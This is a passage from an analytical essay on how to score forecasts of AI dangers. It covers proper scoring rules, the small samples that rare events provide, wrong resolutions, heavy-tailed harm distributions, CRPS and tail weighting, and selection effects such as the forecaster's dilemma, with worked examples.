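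The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear question is also debatable. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave it unresolved as well, because OpenAI's new framework covered only biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI later treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in those two areas. The *ChatGPT agent system card* calls this a precaution and says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5* uses the same wording for that model. The organisers settled on "yes", which is defensible for a question about what OpenAI would report. It is less convincing as a judgement of whether the danger had reached that level, though Epoch AI thinks a later model, GPT-5.2, did reach it.

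| Treatment of the two disputed questions | Brier score | Log score | Against a constant 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical to nuclear "yes", persuasion left out | 0.258 | 0.715 | Loses |
| Chemical to nuclear "yes", persuasion "no" | 0.233 | 0.664 | Wins |
| Both left out | 0.141 | 0.471 | Wins |
| Chemical to nuclear "no", persuasion left out | 0.124 | 0.433 | Wins |

Even without these disputes, three questions would prove very little. If the probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% were exactly right and the three outcomes were independent, the forecast would still have a worse Brier score than the 0.250 of a constant 50% forecast about four times in ten. The outcomes also weren't independent, since one company decided all three and could change its framework for all of them at once.

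The median also isn't any one person's forecast. If three respondents gave cybersecurity and chemical-to-nuclear risks 60% and 10%, 90% and 30%, and 20% and 80%, the medians would be 60% and 30%, a pair of answers that none of them gave. In the real survey, some individuals must have done much better than the median on these questions and others much worse, so the median's score doesn't show how well each of the 421 respondents did.

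The medians also combine forecasts from people who had different information. OpenAI announced its o3 model, with strong test results, while the survey was open. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people on the leaderboard who forecast before the announcement and 275 after. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third overall, writes in Planned Obsolescence that she registered her answers about a week before the announcement.

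### How many rare events a scorer needs

The survey's probabilities were all fairly close to 50%. Many of the dangers that worry evaluators most are much less likely in any one year, and telling good forecasts of these dangers from bad ones takes far more questions.

Suppose many independent events each have a true probability of 1%. One evaluator says 1% every time, and another says 0.1%, underestimating the danger tenfold. How many events would have to be scored before the first evaluator's expected lead reached two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously?

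Let D be the second evaluator's penalty minus the first's on one question, so that a positive D favours the first. Call it D₀ if the event doesn't happen and D₁ if it does. Serafini and colleagues give the mean and variance of such a difference, which for an event with probability q lead to:

Mean = D₀ + q(D₁ − D₀)
Standard deviation = √(q(1 − q)) × |D₁ − D₀|

The standard error of the average over n questions is the standard deviation divided by √n. Setting the mean equal to two standard errors gives n = (2 × standard deviation / mean)².

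| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| D₀, no event | ln(0.99/0.999) = −0.00905 | 0.001² − 0.01² = −0.000099 |
| D₁, event | ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303 | 0.999² − 0.99² = 0.0179 |
| Mean | 0.01407 | 0.000081 |
| Standard deviation | 0.2300 | 0.00179 |
| Questions needed | About 1,070 | About 1,960 |

An institute that forecast 20 separate dangers a year would need more than 50 years to collect enough questions for the log score, and nearly 100 for the Brier score. Even then, its measured lead would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. It would need roughly twice as many questions for an 80% chance of reaching that threshold.

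The questions would also have to be independent, but AI dangers often share causes. If the questions came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes in the same group, the scorer would need about 3,000 questions instead of 1,070. These figures assume that the average difference is normally distributed. Serafini and colleagues consider that approximation unreliable for rare events and small samples, and use exact binomial intervals instead.

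In a short record, the evaluator who says 0.1% will often score better than the one who says 1%, even if 1% is the true probability. Over 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, and then the lower forecast wins on either rule. Overestimates are much easier to detect. If the rival said 10% instead of 0.1%, the same formula would give about 45 questions for the log score and 20 for the Brier score, though the approximation is very rough with so few events. With only a few dozen outcomes, a scorer can therefore find evidence against evaluators who exaggerate rare dangers, but hardly any against those who underestimate them.

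The Brier score has a further weakness when a set of questions mixes rare and common events. The accurate evaluator's expected lead on each rare question is only 0.000081. If the complacent evaluator says 60% on one even-odds question, the accurate one says 50%, and the event happens, the complacent evaluator gains 0.09. The accurate evaluator would need about 1,100 rare questions to make up that loss under the Brier score, but only 13 under the log score.

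Jewson (2004) argues in *The problem with the Brier score* for abandoning the score because of how it handles rare events. If an event has a true probability of 10%, a forecast of 0% has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25%, because the excess penalty is the squared distance from the true probability (0.01 versus 0.0225). Jewson considers the 0% forecast a disaster because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, whereas he considers the 25% forecast only a little high.

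The Brier score is still proper, since 10% scores better than either 0% or 25%. The disagreement is about which mistakes are worse. Someone for whom each percentage point of unnecessary worry does the same small harm might reasonably choose 0% over 25%, but someone guarding against a catastrophe would not. Serafini and colleagues likewise suggest that the log score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

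Proper rules can also rank forecasters differently in practice. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained copies of one language model to forecast news events, each with a different proper rule, and tested them on 965 new questions. The copy trained with the log score had the best log score and calibration, while the copy trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score and discrimination. However, their Brier scores differed only slightly (0.1653 against 0.1648), and the main comparison used only one training run for each rule.

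### Wrong and ambiguous resolutions

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for predicting the recorded outcome, which may differ from what happened. If a share e of resolutions is wrong at random, an event with true probability q is recorded as "yes" with probability q + e(1 − 2q). If q is 1% and e is 2%, that probability is almost 3%.

Suppose each of 1,000 events has a 1% chance of happening, and 2% of the outcomes are recorded incorrectly. About 10 events would happen, but the record would show about 30, two-thirds of them false. An evaluator who said 3% for every event would score better than one who correctly said 1%. A 2% error rate is realistic, since Paleka and colleagues cite a set of questions in which an AI search tool resolved between 1% and 5% incorrectly.

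Errors can also be mostly in one direction. Suppose models cause serious harm in 10% of cases, but investigators trace the harm back to the model in only half of those cases. The record will show 5%, and an evaluator who said 10% will look alarmist. Adding more questions won't help, because they will have the same fault. The scorer would need to check a sample of the "no" resolutions carefully to estimate how many events the record misses.

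With ordered levels, the scorer's choice of how to classify an ambiguous outcome can nearly double the penalty. In MIT FutureTech's example, an expert gives the five levels 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points. A $50 billion loss would fall in the gap between severe and catastrophic. The expert's ranked probability score would be 0.93 if the scorer counted the loss as severe and 1.83 if the scorer counted it as catastrophic.

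One remedy is for the scorer to state how likely each resolution is to be right and weight the penalties by those probabilities. If a scorer is 70% confident in the "yes" on the chemical-to-nuclear question, the Brier penalty for the median forecast of 30% is 0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 0.37, instead of 0.49. With persuasion left out, the median forecast scores worse than a constant 50% only if the scorer's confidence in that "yes" is above 94% for the Brier score or 92% for the log score. Given OpenAI's wording, I would not expect many careful scorers to be that confident.

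Such disputes affect the scores of bolder forecasters more. Metaculus' copy of the same question, *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*, at one point showed a 10% chance. That forecast has a log score of 2.30 if the answer is "yes" and 0.11 if it is "no".

Forecasters may also be predicting how someone will resolve the question. Epoch AI found that some respondents expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risk levels, and thinks this is a small part of why they underestimated the chance of a rise. A low probability from such a respondent could reflect distrust of the company instead of confidence that its models were safe. A reader can tell which from a written explanation, but not from the score.

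### Whether one mistake should cost everything

Under the log score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset. Jewson thinks this penalty is right, because nobody can be completely certain. Adding up log scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities the forecaster gave to everything that happened, so a single zero means the forecaster in effect called the actual course of events impossible.

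The argument is especially strong for catastrophic dangers. A government that believed an evaluator's forecast of 0% would have no reason to spend anything on protection, while a forecast of 1% would leave it some reason to prepare. If the catastrophe happened, the Brier score would give the 0% forecast its maximum penalty of 1 point, barely more than the 0.98 it would give the 1% forecast.

The case against an unlimited penalty is that one question can decide the whole comparison, and it may be a question with a typing error or a wrong resolution. Some forms accept only whole percentages, so a forecaster who believes 0.3% has to choose between 0% and 1%. An evaluator who was wrong once in 1,000 questions also gets the same infinite score as one who was wrong 500 times.

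Very small probabilities cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose an evaluator has an average penalty of 0.30 on 99 questions and a rival has an average of 0.35 on all 100. If the evaluator gave the last event a probability of 0.01% and it happened, the penalty of 9.21 raises their average to 0.39, which is worse than the rival's. That result is fair if the event was a real catastrophe that the evaluator had dismissed, but not if someone recorded the outcome incorrectly.

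A cap is a reasonable compromise. Turtel and colleagues raised every probability below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowered every probability above 99.9% to 99.9%, which limits the penalty to about 6.9. The capped score is still proper, but not strictly proper at the extremes, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.01% gets the same score by reporting 0.1% or 0%.

The cap should depend on how rare the events are and how reliable the records are. With a floor of 1%, the evaluators who said 1% and 0.1% would have identical scores, however many questions they answered. With a floor of 0.0001%, an evaluator could lose 13.8 points from a single event wrongly recorded as "yes", as much as from 20 forecasts of 50%. For rare dangers, the log score with a cap announced in advance is probably the best main score, with the Brier score alongside it to show whether the winner depends on a few very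 small probabilities.

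## Scoring quantities when a few errors are enormous

Unlike a probability forecast, which can miss by at most 100 percentage points, a forecast of damage in dollars can miss by any amount. If the damage is heavy-tailed, with a few extreme values accounting for much of the total, one missed catastrophe can outweigh all of an evaluator's other errors. The review *Forecasting* (2020) lists earthquakes, floods, pandemics and wars as examples of heavy-tailed phenomena. Harm from AI may be another, though the record is too short to show how heavy its tail is.

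### A correct forecast that usually looks too high

Suppose the harm from each AI incident, in millions of dollars, follows a Pareto distribution with shape 1.2 and a minimum of 1. The chance that an incident causes more than $x million of harm is then x^(−1.2). A smaller shape would mean a heavier tail.

Mean = 1.2 / (1.2 − 1) = 6
Median = 2^(1/1.2) = 1.78

The variance is infinite, as it is for any shape parameter of 2 or less. The worst 1% of incidents, those above $46 million, account for 46% of the expected harm.

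One evaluator, the mean forecaster, predicts $6 million for every incident. That is the correct mean, but the actual harm is lower 88% of the time (1 − 6^(−1.2)), so anyone who counts overestimates will think this evaluator alarmist. Another, the median forecaster, predicts $1.78 million and is too high exactly half the time. But $1.78 million is less than a third of the expected harm, so a compensation fund that relied on this forecast would collect too little money.

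Absolute error favours the median forecaster. In millions of dollars, the expected absolute error of a forecast c is 10c^(−0.2) + c − 6, which is 4.69 for the median and 6.99 for the mean. The mean forecaster has only a small advantage when a catastrophe happens. If an incident does $1 billion of harm, the error is $994 million for the mean and about $998 million for the median, a difference of $4.22 million. The median forecaster has the same $4.22 million advantage on every incident below $1.78 million, which is half of them.

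Squared error favours the mean forecaster only in the long run. The expected squared error is infinite for both forecasters, but the expected difference between them is finite, at (6 − 1.78)², or 17.8. In any given sample, the mean forecaster scores better only if the average harm exceeds $3.89 million, the midpoint between the two forecasts. In 37% of samples of 100 incidents, no incident falls in the worst 1% of the distribution, and the expected average in those samples is only about $3.2 million. A short record can therefore easily put the wrong forecaster first, even when scored with the right measure.

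### Matching the measure to the quantity

An error measure is consistent for a quantity, such as the mean, if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting that quantity. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that comparisons can go badly wrong unless the measure is consistent for whatever the forecaster was asked to report. Squared error suits means and absolute error suits medians. Quantile loss suits quantiles, such as the level that harm has a 90% chance of staying below. For a forecast x of the quantile τ and an outcome y, it is:

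τ(y − x) if y is above x
(1 − τ)(x − y) if y is at or below x

With τ at 0.9, a forecast that is $10 million too low receives a penalty of 9, and one that is $10 million too high receives a penalty of 1. The best forecast in the Pareto example is then $6.81 million.

A scorer needs two of these measures for the expert panel's forecast of US cybercrime losses under rapid AI progress. The experts' median was $70 billion, which should be scored with absolute error. They also gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more, so $93 billion is their 75% quantile and should be scored with quantile loss, with τ at 0.75. Scoring it as a best guess would wrongly treat a deliberately high number as an exaggeration. If losses reached $100 billion, the quantile forecast would lose 5.25 points.

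Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price to show how much the mismatch can matter. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true mean each day. An "optimist" always predicted 5 and a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error divided by outcome | Error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
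| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician lost to people who ignored the data on three of the four measures. If the statistician had known that forecasts would be scored by absolute error, they could have reported the median and scored 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a forecast should announce beforehand either the measure or the quantity they want, such as the median. Someone who asks only "How much damage will AI-enabled cyberattacks do?" hasn't specified either one.

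Gneiting lists QLIKE as another measure that, like squared error, is consistent for the mean. For a positive forecast x and outcome y, it is y/x − ln(y/x) − 1. In the Pareto example its expected value is finite, at 0.96 for the mean forecaster and 2.11 for the median forecaster. The mean forecaster scores better whenever harm in the sample averages more than $3.08 million, compared with $3.89 million under squared error, so the result depends less on whether the sample includes a catastrophe.

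No consistent measure exists for some quantities, such as the average harm in the worst 10% of cases. That average is $40.9 million in the example and is probably what many governments most want to know. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) point out in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that a scorer can judge it if the forecaster also reports the quantile at which the worst cases begin.

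### A competition that favoured "no change"

Researchers who forecast wars have learned about mismatched measures from experience. VIEWS, a project that forecasts political violence, ran a competition to predict changes in monthly conflict deaths in Africa, measured on a log scale. Its organisers wanted to reward forecasters for getting the direction right, so they introduced a measure called TADDA. TADDA is the absolute error plus a penalty when the forecast and the outcome are changes of more than about 5% in opposite directions.

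On this measure, no submitted model beat a forecast that predicted no change for every place and month. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (Bracher, Rüter and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty makes it risky to predict any sizeable change. In one example, a forecaster's beliefs about the change have a mean of 0.167 and a median of 0.120, but the forecaster would get the best expected TADDA score by reporting only 0.060. Reporting zero gives a better expected score than reporting the mean (0.216 against 0.219, where lower is better). Most teams had built their models to minimise squared error, so they were in effect reporting means.

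To test the explanation, Bracher and colleagues built a simple model from the latest nine months of deaths in each country and used it to make two sets of forecasts, one for each measure.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| VIEWS's combined model | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Simple model, reporting means | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Simple model, tailored to TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

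The "no change" forecast is the worst of the four on squared error but second best on TADDA. It also benefited from the data, since 72% of the observed changes were zero. The competition's judges decided to rely mainly on squared error. In a contest about AI dangers, a penalty like TADDA would encourage evaluators to predict that next year will be like this one, which would make their warnings least useful.

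### Scoring a whole distribution

For its next challenge, VIEWS asked for a full probability distribution instead of a single number. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) explains that forecasts with the same mean can imply very different risks. For example, a forecast with a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths has a mean of 1.2 deaths, and so does one with a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of two. An aid agency would prepare very differently for the two.

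The main measure in the challenge was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome of z or less, and y is the outcome, then:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was z or less and 0 otherwise. The score is in the same units as the quantity, lower is better, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. Hegre and colleagues work through an example with two models:

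| Model | Score if 0 die | Score if 101 die |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 0 deaths, 10% of 101 | 1.01 | 81.81 |
| 50% chance of 0 deaths, 50% of 120 | 30 | 30 |

For the top right figure, F is 0.9 from 0 to 101, so the score is 0.9² × 101 = 81.81. With one outcome of each kind, the cautious model has the better (lower) average score, 30 against 41.41. If nine outcomes in ten were zero, the other model would have the better average, 9.09 against 30.

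The CRPS is proper, but it rewards knowledge of a rare disaster very little. Suppose the true risk is a 1% chance of 120 deaths. A forecaster who states that risk exactly has an expected score of 1.188, and one who always says zero has an expected score of 1.200. By the formula used earlier for rare events, the expected lead would reach two standard errors after about 1,580 independent cases.

This is a practical problem in the VIEWS data, where 87% of country-months had no deaths. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which describes one of the entries, found only marginal differences between its models' scores, but a simulation suggested that these probably reflected sizeable differences in forecast quality. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the challenge, reported that a simple benchmark built from past deaths led the rankings by February 2025.

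### The AI Digest survey on different scales

A scorer also has to choose the scale on which to measure an error. This choice matters a lot for the AI Digest survey, whose questions covered test scores, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

The log error below is the natural logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome. The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. The last column compares the remaining shares, 1 − p, such as the share of tasks that models failed.

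| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Miss in points | Log | Logit | Log of remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 0.28 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Public concern | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
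| Revenue | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | – | 0.64 | – | – |

Epoch AI's analysis treats the revenue forecast as the survey's most striking miss and describes public concern as somewhat overestimated. But the concern forecast was off by a larger factor. It was 3.2 times the outcome, while revenue was 1.9 times its forecast. With percentage errors, which miss is larger depends on the denominator. As a percentage of the outcome, the misses are 47% for revenue and 220% for concern. As a percentage of the forecast, they are 90% and 69%.

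Among the five percentage questions, public concern has the fourth-largest error in percentage points but the largest in logits. The OSWorld and SWE-bench errors are almost equal in logits, although the OSWorld error is nearly twice as large in points. With the log of the remainder, the SWE-bench error is clearly larger than the OSWorld error, because respondents expected models to fail 12% of the software tasks and the models failed 19.1%.

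The right order depends on the purpose. A party strategist deciding whether AI would sway an election could treat 2% and 0.625% as the same answer, so percentage points are the sensible scale. A company deciding whether to let a model repair software unsupervised cares about the share of failures. Someone who wants to know whether forecasters understand how fast a small movement grows should use logs.

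The size of a miss in logits also depends heavily on the true maximum score. Epoch AI thinks that 5–10% of SWE-bench questions are probably flawed. If 10% were impossible to solve, rescaling the forecast and the result to a 90% maximum would raise the miss from 0.55 to 1.60 logits, making it worse than the Cybench miss. The recorded outcome can matter just as much. The OSWorld result was 66.3% before it was revised, and using that figure would make the miss half as large in points and smaller than the SWE-bench miss.

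The survey caused part of the revenue miss by giving respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The companies' total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. A forecast of triple the later figure, or $19.2 billion, would have reduced the log error from 0.64 to 0.46. Respondents were also overconfident on this question. Only 57.7% of their 80% intervals contained the true revenue, compared with 87.0% for SWE-bench, though all 111 revenue intervals were scored against a single surprising outcome.

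### What a log scale does to forecasts of growth

Epidemics and AI revenue can both grow exponentially, and a log scale turns errors in the final number into errors in the growth rate. Suppose revenue starts at $10 billion and quadruples to $40 billion. One evaluator expected it to double and another expected it to grow eightfold. Both were off by a factor of two, but their raw errors are $20 billion and $40 billion. Scoring by raw error therefore penalizes overestimates of growth more than underestimates by the same factor.

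*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared the raw and log scales using COVID-19 forecasts from seven models for 32 European locations. On the raw scale, large countries and epidemic peaks dominated the average scores, and models scored worst when they predicted further rises after cases had begun to fall. Missing the start of a new wave, when numbers were still low, hurt their scores more on the log scale. The model that did better on a single forecast was usually the same on both scales, but rankings based on average scores changed noticeably. A combination of all the models ranked first on both.

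For AI dangers, catching the start of a wave may matter more. But many dangers do no recorded harm in a given year, and zero has no logarithm. Evaluators usually solve this by adding a small constant to every forecast and outcome, and the choice of constant can determine the result. Suppose an evaluator forecasts $1,000 of harm from one danger and none occurs, and forecasts $100 million from another that does $10 billion. With a constant of $1, the log errors are 6.9 and 4.6, so the $1,000 miss counts for more than the $9.9 billion one. With a constant of $1 million, the errors are 0.001 and 4.6. Bosse and colleagues found that a very small constant gave the least affected locations the most weight.

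The CRPS stays proper if a scorer takes logs of the forecasts and outcomes before calculating it, but not if the scorer takes the log of the finished CRPS. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, forecasters did best on the second version by understating their uncertainty by a tenth.

VIEWS switched from logs to raw counts for its second challenge. In the preprint *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), the organisers explain that the constant added before taking logs is arbitrary and matters a great deal when most outcomes are zero. They also expected raw counts to reward models that raised their forecasts above zero.

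### What common remedies ask forecasters for

Scorers who worry about enormous errors often trim them, cap them, take medians or use logs. Each remedy makes the average more stable, but it also changes which forecast gets the best expected score. These are the best forecasts for the Pareto example, where the true mean is $6 million:

| Measure | Best forecast ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Squared error or QLIKE | 6.00 |
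| Squared error, with outcomes capped at $46.4 million | 3.68 |
| Squared error, leaving out the worst 1% of incidents | 3.25 |
| Huber loss, changing over at an error of $5 million | 2.67 |
| Squared error of logs | 2.30 |
| Average absolute error, raw or log | 1.78 |
| Average absolute error, with each error capped at $5 million | 1.64 |
| Median absolute error | 1.39 |

Huber loss penalizes small errors by their square but large errors only in proportion to their size. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) shows that forecasters get the best expected score on measures of this family by reporting a particular quantity, which is the mean or the median only in special cases. A forecaster who reports the true mean will look too pessimistic under every remedy in the table except QLIKE.

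Trimming is right for faulty records. Bosse and colleagues, for example, left out negative case counts and other data anomalies. They also removed a few wildly wrong forecasts, less than 0.2% of each model's total, to make the effect of the log scale easier to see, but they advise against this in an ordinary evaluation. In the example, trimming the worst 1% of AI incidents as outliers would remove 46% of the expected harm.

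The median error measures how an evaluator does in a typical case. If catastrophes are rare, an evaluator could miss every one by a factor of a thousand without changing their median error. A log scale counts such a miss, but gives it the same weight as forecasting $10 for an incident that cost $10,000. A log scale is therefore reasonable for testing whether someone can estimate orders of magnitude, but poor for choosing who should advise a disaster fund.

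Capping a score keeps a single wrong entry from distorting a comparison, but it also hides how far an outcome went beyond the cap. One secondary measure in the second VIEWS challenge is a log score that sorts deaths into bins and limits the penalty to 6.92. Its top bin starts at 1,001 deaths in a month, so a forecast of 2,000 scores the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 people die.

### Giving more weight to large outcomes

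The threshold-weighted CRPS tries to concentrate on large outcomes without changing what forecasters should report:

Weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

A scorer interested only in harm above $10 million would set the weight w(z) to 1 above that level and 0 below it. Every incident still counts, because a forecaster who gave high odds to a disaster loses points when none happens. Counting every incident keeps the score proper, whereas scoring only the extreme outcomes does not.

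*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) tested the weighted score on three simulated forecasters. One used all the available information, another knew only the long-run distribution, and a third deliberately forecast far too high. With the weight on the top 5% of outcomes, they scored 0.018, 0.019 and 0.575 respectively, where lower is better. The score ranked them correctly but barely separated the first two.

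Weighting a score doesn't add evidence about rare events. Lerch and colleagues tested how reliably different scores identify the better of two forecasts, and in their first simulations weighted scores had no general advantage over the ordinary log score. A weighted score can also hide errors below its threshold. If the threshold is $10 million, an evaluator could be wrong about every smaller incident and still get a perfect score, so the scorer should also publish the ordinary CRPS.

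Even above the threshold, the score can penalize a large error only slightly. In the Pareto example, a rival who reports a shape of 2 instead of 1.2 gives harm above $100 million a 0.01% chance, when the true chance is 0.4%, forty times higher. The rival's expected CRPS is only 3% worse than that of an evaluator who reports the true distribution (4.42 against 4.29). With all the weight above $10 million, the gap shrinks to less than 1% (3.15 against 3.13).

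### Why no score can verify the far tail

Brehmer and Strokorb prove that this weakness affects all proper scoring rules. If a forecast mixes the true distribution with a small share of a heavier-tailed one, its expected score approaches that of the true distribution as the share shrinks towards zero. But however small the share, the heavier tail dominates at extreme enough values, so the forecast gets the far tail wrong.

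Suppose the true shape is 2 and an evaluator reports a mixture of 99.9% shape 2 and 0.1% shape 1.2. The expected CRPS rises by about 0.00000014, too little to detect with any realistic number of incidents. Yet the mixture gives an incident costing over $1 trillion 64 times its true probability, and the ratio grows for larger losses. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that no error measure is consistent for the number that describes how heavy a tail is, so asking forecasters for that number directly doesn't help.

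*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the result, arguing that proper scores are no help in judging tail behaviour. It proposes checking calibration in the tail instead, by comparing how often outcomes exceed high levels, and by how much, with what the forecasts implied. This test is more direct but still requires extreme events to have happened. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also warns that machine-learning forecasts with nearly equal scores can still have different tails.

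The theorem is about the limit of ever larger outcomes, so a scorer can still check many forecasts. For example, the Brier and log scores work as usual for the yes-or-no question of whether harm exceeds $10 billion in a given year. In the trillion-dollar example, both probabilities are below one in a billion, and few decisions would depend on the difference. The result matters most when someone uses a good record on ordinary incidents as proof that an evaluator understands the worst ones.

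### The case against single-number forecasts

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that single-number forecasts of heavy-tailed quantities are a mistake, and that policy should respond to the statistical properties of the risk. They were replying to John Ioannidis and colleagues about COVID-19. According to *Forecasting*, Taleb's rule of thumb is to treat any quantity with a tail shape of 2.5 or less as practically unpredictable, because its average takes too long to settle. The Pareto example has a tail shape of 1.2, well inside that range.

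The criticism also applies to yes-or-no forecasts. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), by Taleb and co-authors, points out that a small error in a probability can accompany an unlimited error in the quantity that matters. Suppose two evaluators agree that an incident has a 0.4% chance of exceeding $100 million. If they model losses above that level with a Pareto distribution, one using a shape parameter of 1.2 and the other 1.1, they expect such incidents to cost an average of $600 million and $1.1 billion respectively. Both would still receive the same Brier score, because they gave the same probability.

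*The Probability Conflation* was a reply to Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his research on superforecasters, and colleagues. They had challenged Taleb's side to produce a track record, such as the returns of an investment programme that protects against extreme losses. Taleb and co-authors answered that one programme's record couldn't settle a mathematical point about yes-or-no forecasts. They are right about the mathematics, but Tetlock's side also has a fair complaint. A government must still decide how much to spend on protection, and it can't learn whose judgement to trust if nobody makes claims that could turn out to be wrong.

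The argument is much weaker against forecasts that give several probabilities instead of one number. An evaluator could state the chances that AI-enabled attacks will cost more than $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion in a year. A scorer can check each probability, though the highest level will take longest, and a reader can see how quickly the evaluator thinks the probability falls as losses grow. If two evaluators agree up to $100 billion and disagree beyond it, the reader can't tell from their records who is more accurate and has to compare their reasons.

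## Choosing which forecasts and outcomes to count

Even a sound measure gives misleading results when applied to a badly chosen set of forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months and found that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of AI progress. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, which covers part of the same period, found mostly overestimates. Much of the disagreement comes from which forecasts each writer collected and when they graded them.

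### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to ask how good the forecasts were only after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues recall the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

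Forecasters who expect scrutiny only after disasters do best by always predicting one. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, and they demonstrate it with the same three simulated forecasters that they used to test the threshold-weighted score. Each outcome Y is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know and a part that nobody can:

Y = μ + noise, where μ has variance 1/3 and the noise has variance 2/3

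Both parts are normally distributed around zero. The ideal forecaster knows μ and reports it. An uninformed forecaster always reports the long-run average, zero. An exaggerator knows μ but reports μ + 2.5. Over 10,000 outcomes, their errors were:

| Forecaster | Absolute error, all outcomes | Absolute error, largest 5% | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
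| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Exaggerator | 2.51 | 1.16 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The exaggerator's average error is about four times the ideal forecaster's, but the exaggerator does better on the largest 5% of outcomes. Asking for full probability distributions doesn't fix this. On the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better, the ideal forecaster scores 0.46 overall and the exaggerator 2.05, but on the largest outcomes the ideal forecaster scores 0.96 and the exaggerator 0.79.

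An outcome usually gets into the top 5% because both μ and the noise are high. Outcomes in that group average about 2.06, but μ averages only 0.69, a third of that. The ideal forecasts are therefore about 1.4 too low on average, since nobody could have known in advance which cases would have the large noise. The exaggerated forecasts are about 1.1 too high on average.

The order reverses only when outcomes are hard to predict. If μ accounted for more than about 39% of the variation, rather than the third it accounts for here, the ideal forecaster would win on squared error even on the largest 5% of outcomes. The dilemma is therefore a bigger problem for forecasts of AI catastrophes than for forecasts of next month's score on a test with a steady trend.

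### Grouping by forecast instead of by outcome

A scorer can avoid the problem by grouping cases by forecast. Outcomes average 1 both when the ideal forecaster predicts 1 and when the exaggerator predicts 3.5, so the scorer can see that the exaggerator's forecast is too high.

Grouping by outcome has no such standard to check against. Tichy (2023) explains why in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, using supermarket sales. A forecast of an item's average daily sales is always above zero, so it was too high for any item that sold nothing on a given day. A manager who checked only those items would conclude that the forecaster always overestimates, even if the forecasts were perfect. Whether an outcome suggests that the forecast was too high or too low also depends on what is normal. Ten sales in a day probably means the forecast was too low for a small luxury car dealer, but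 too high for a supermarket's orange juice.

The same thing happens with dangerous models. Suppose an institute gives 10 of 100 models a 30% chance of proving dangerous and the other 90 a 2% chance. Three of the ten and two of the ninety prove dangerous, almost exactly as the forecasts implied. A doomsayer had given all 100 models a 90% chance, and a complacent rival had given them all 0%. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

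| Models scored | Institute | Doomsayer | Complacent rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.041 | 0.770 | 0.050 |
| The 5 dangerous ones | 0.678 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
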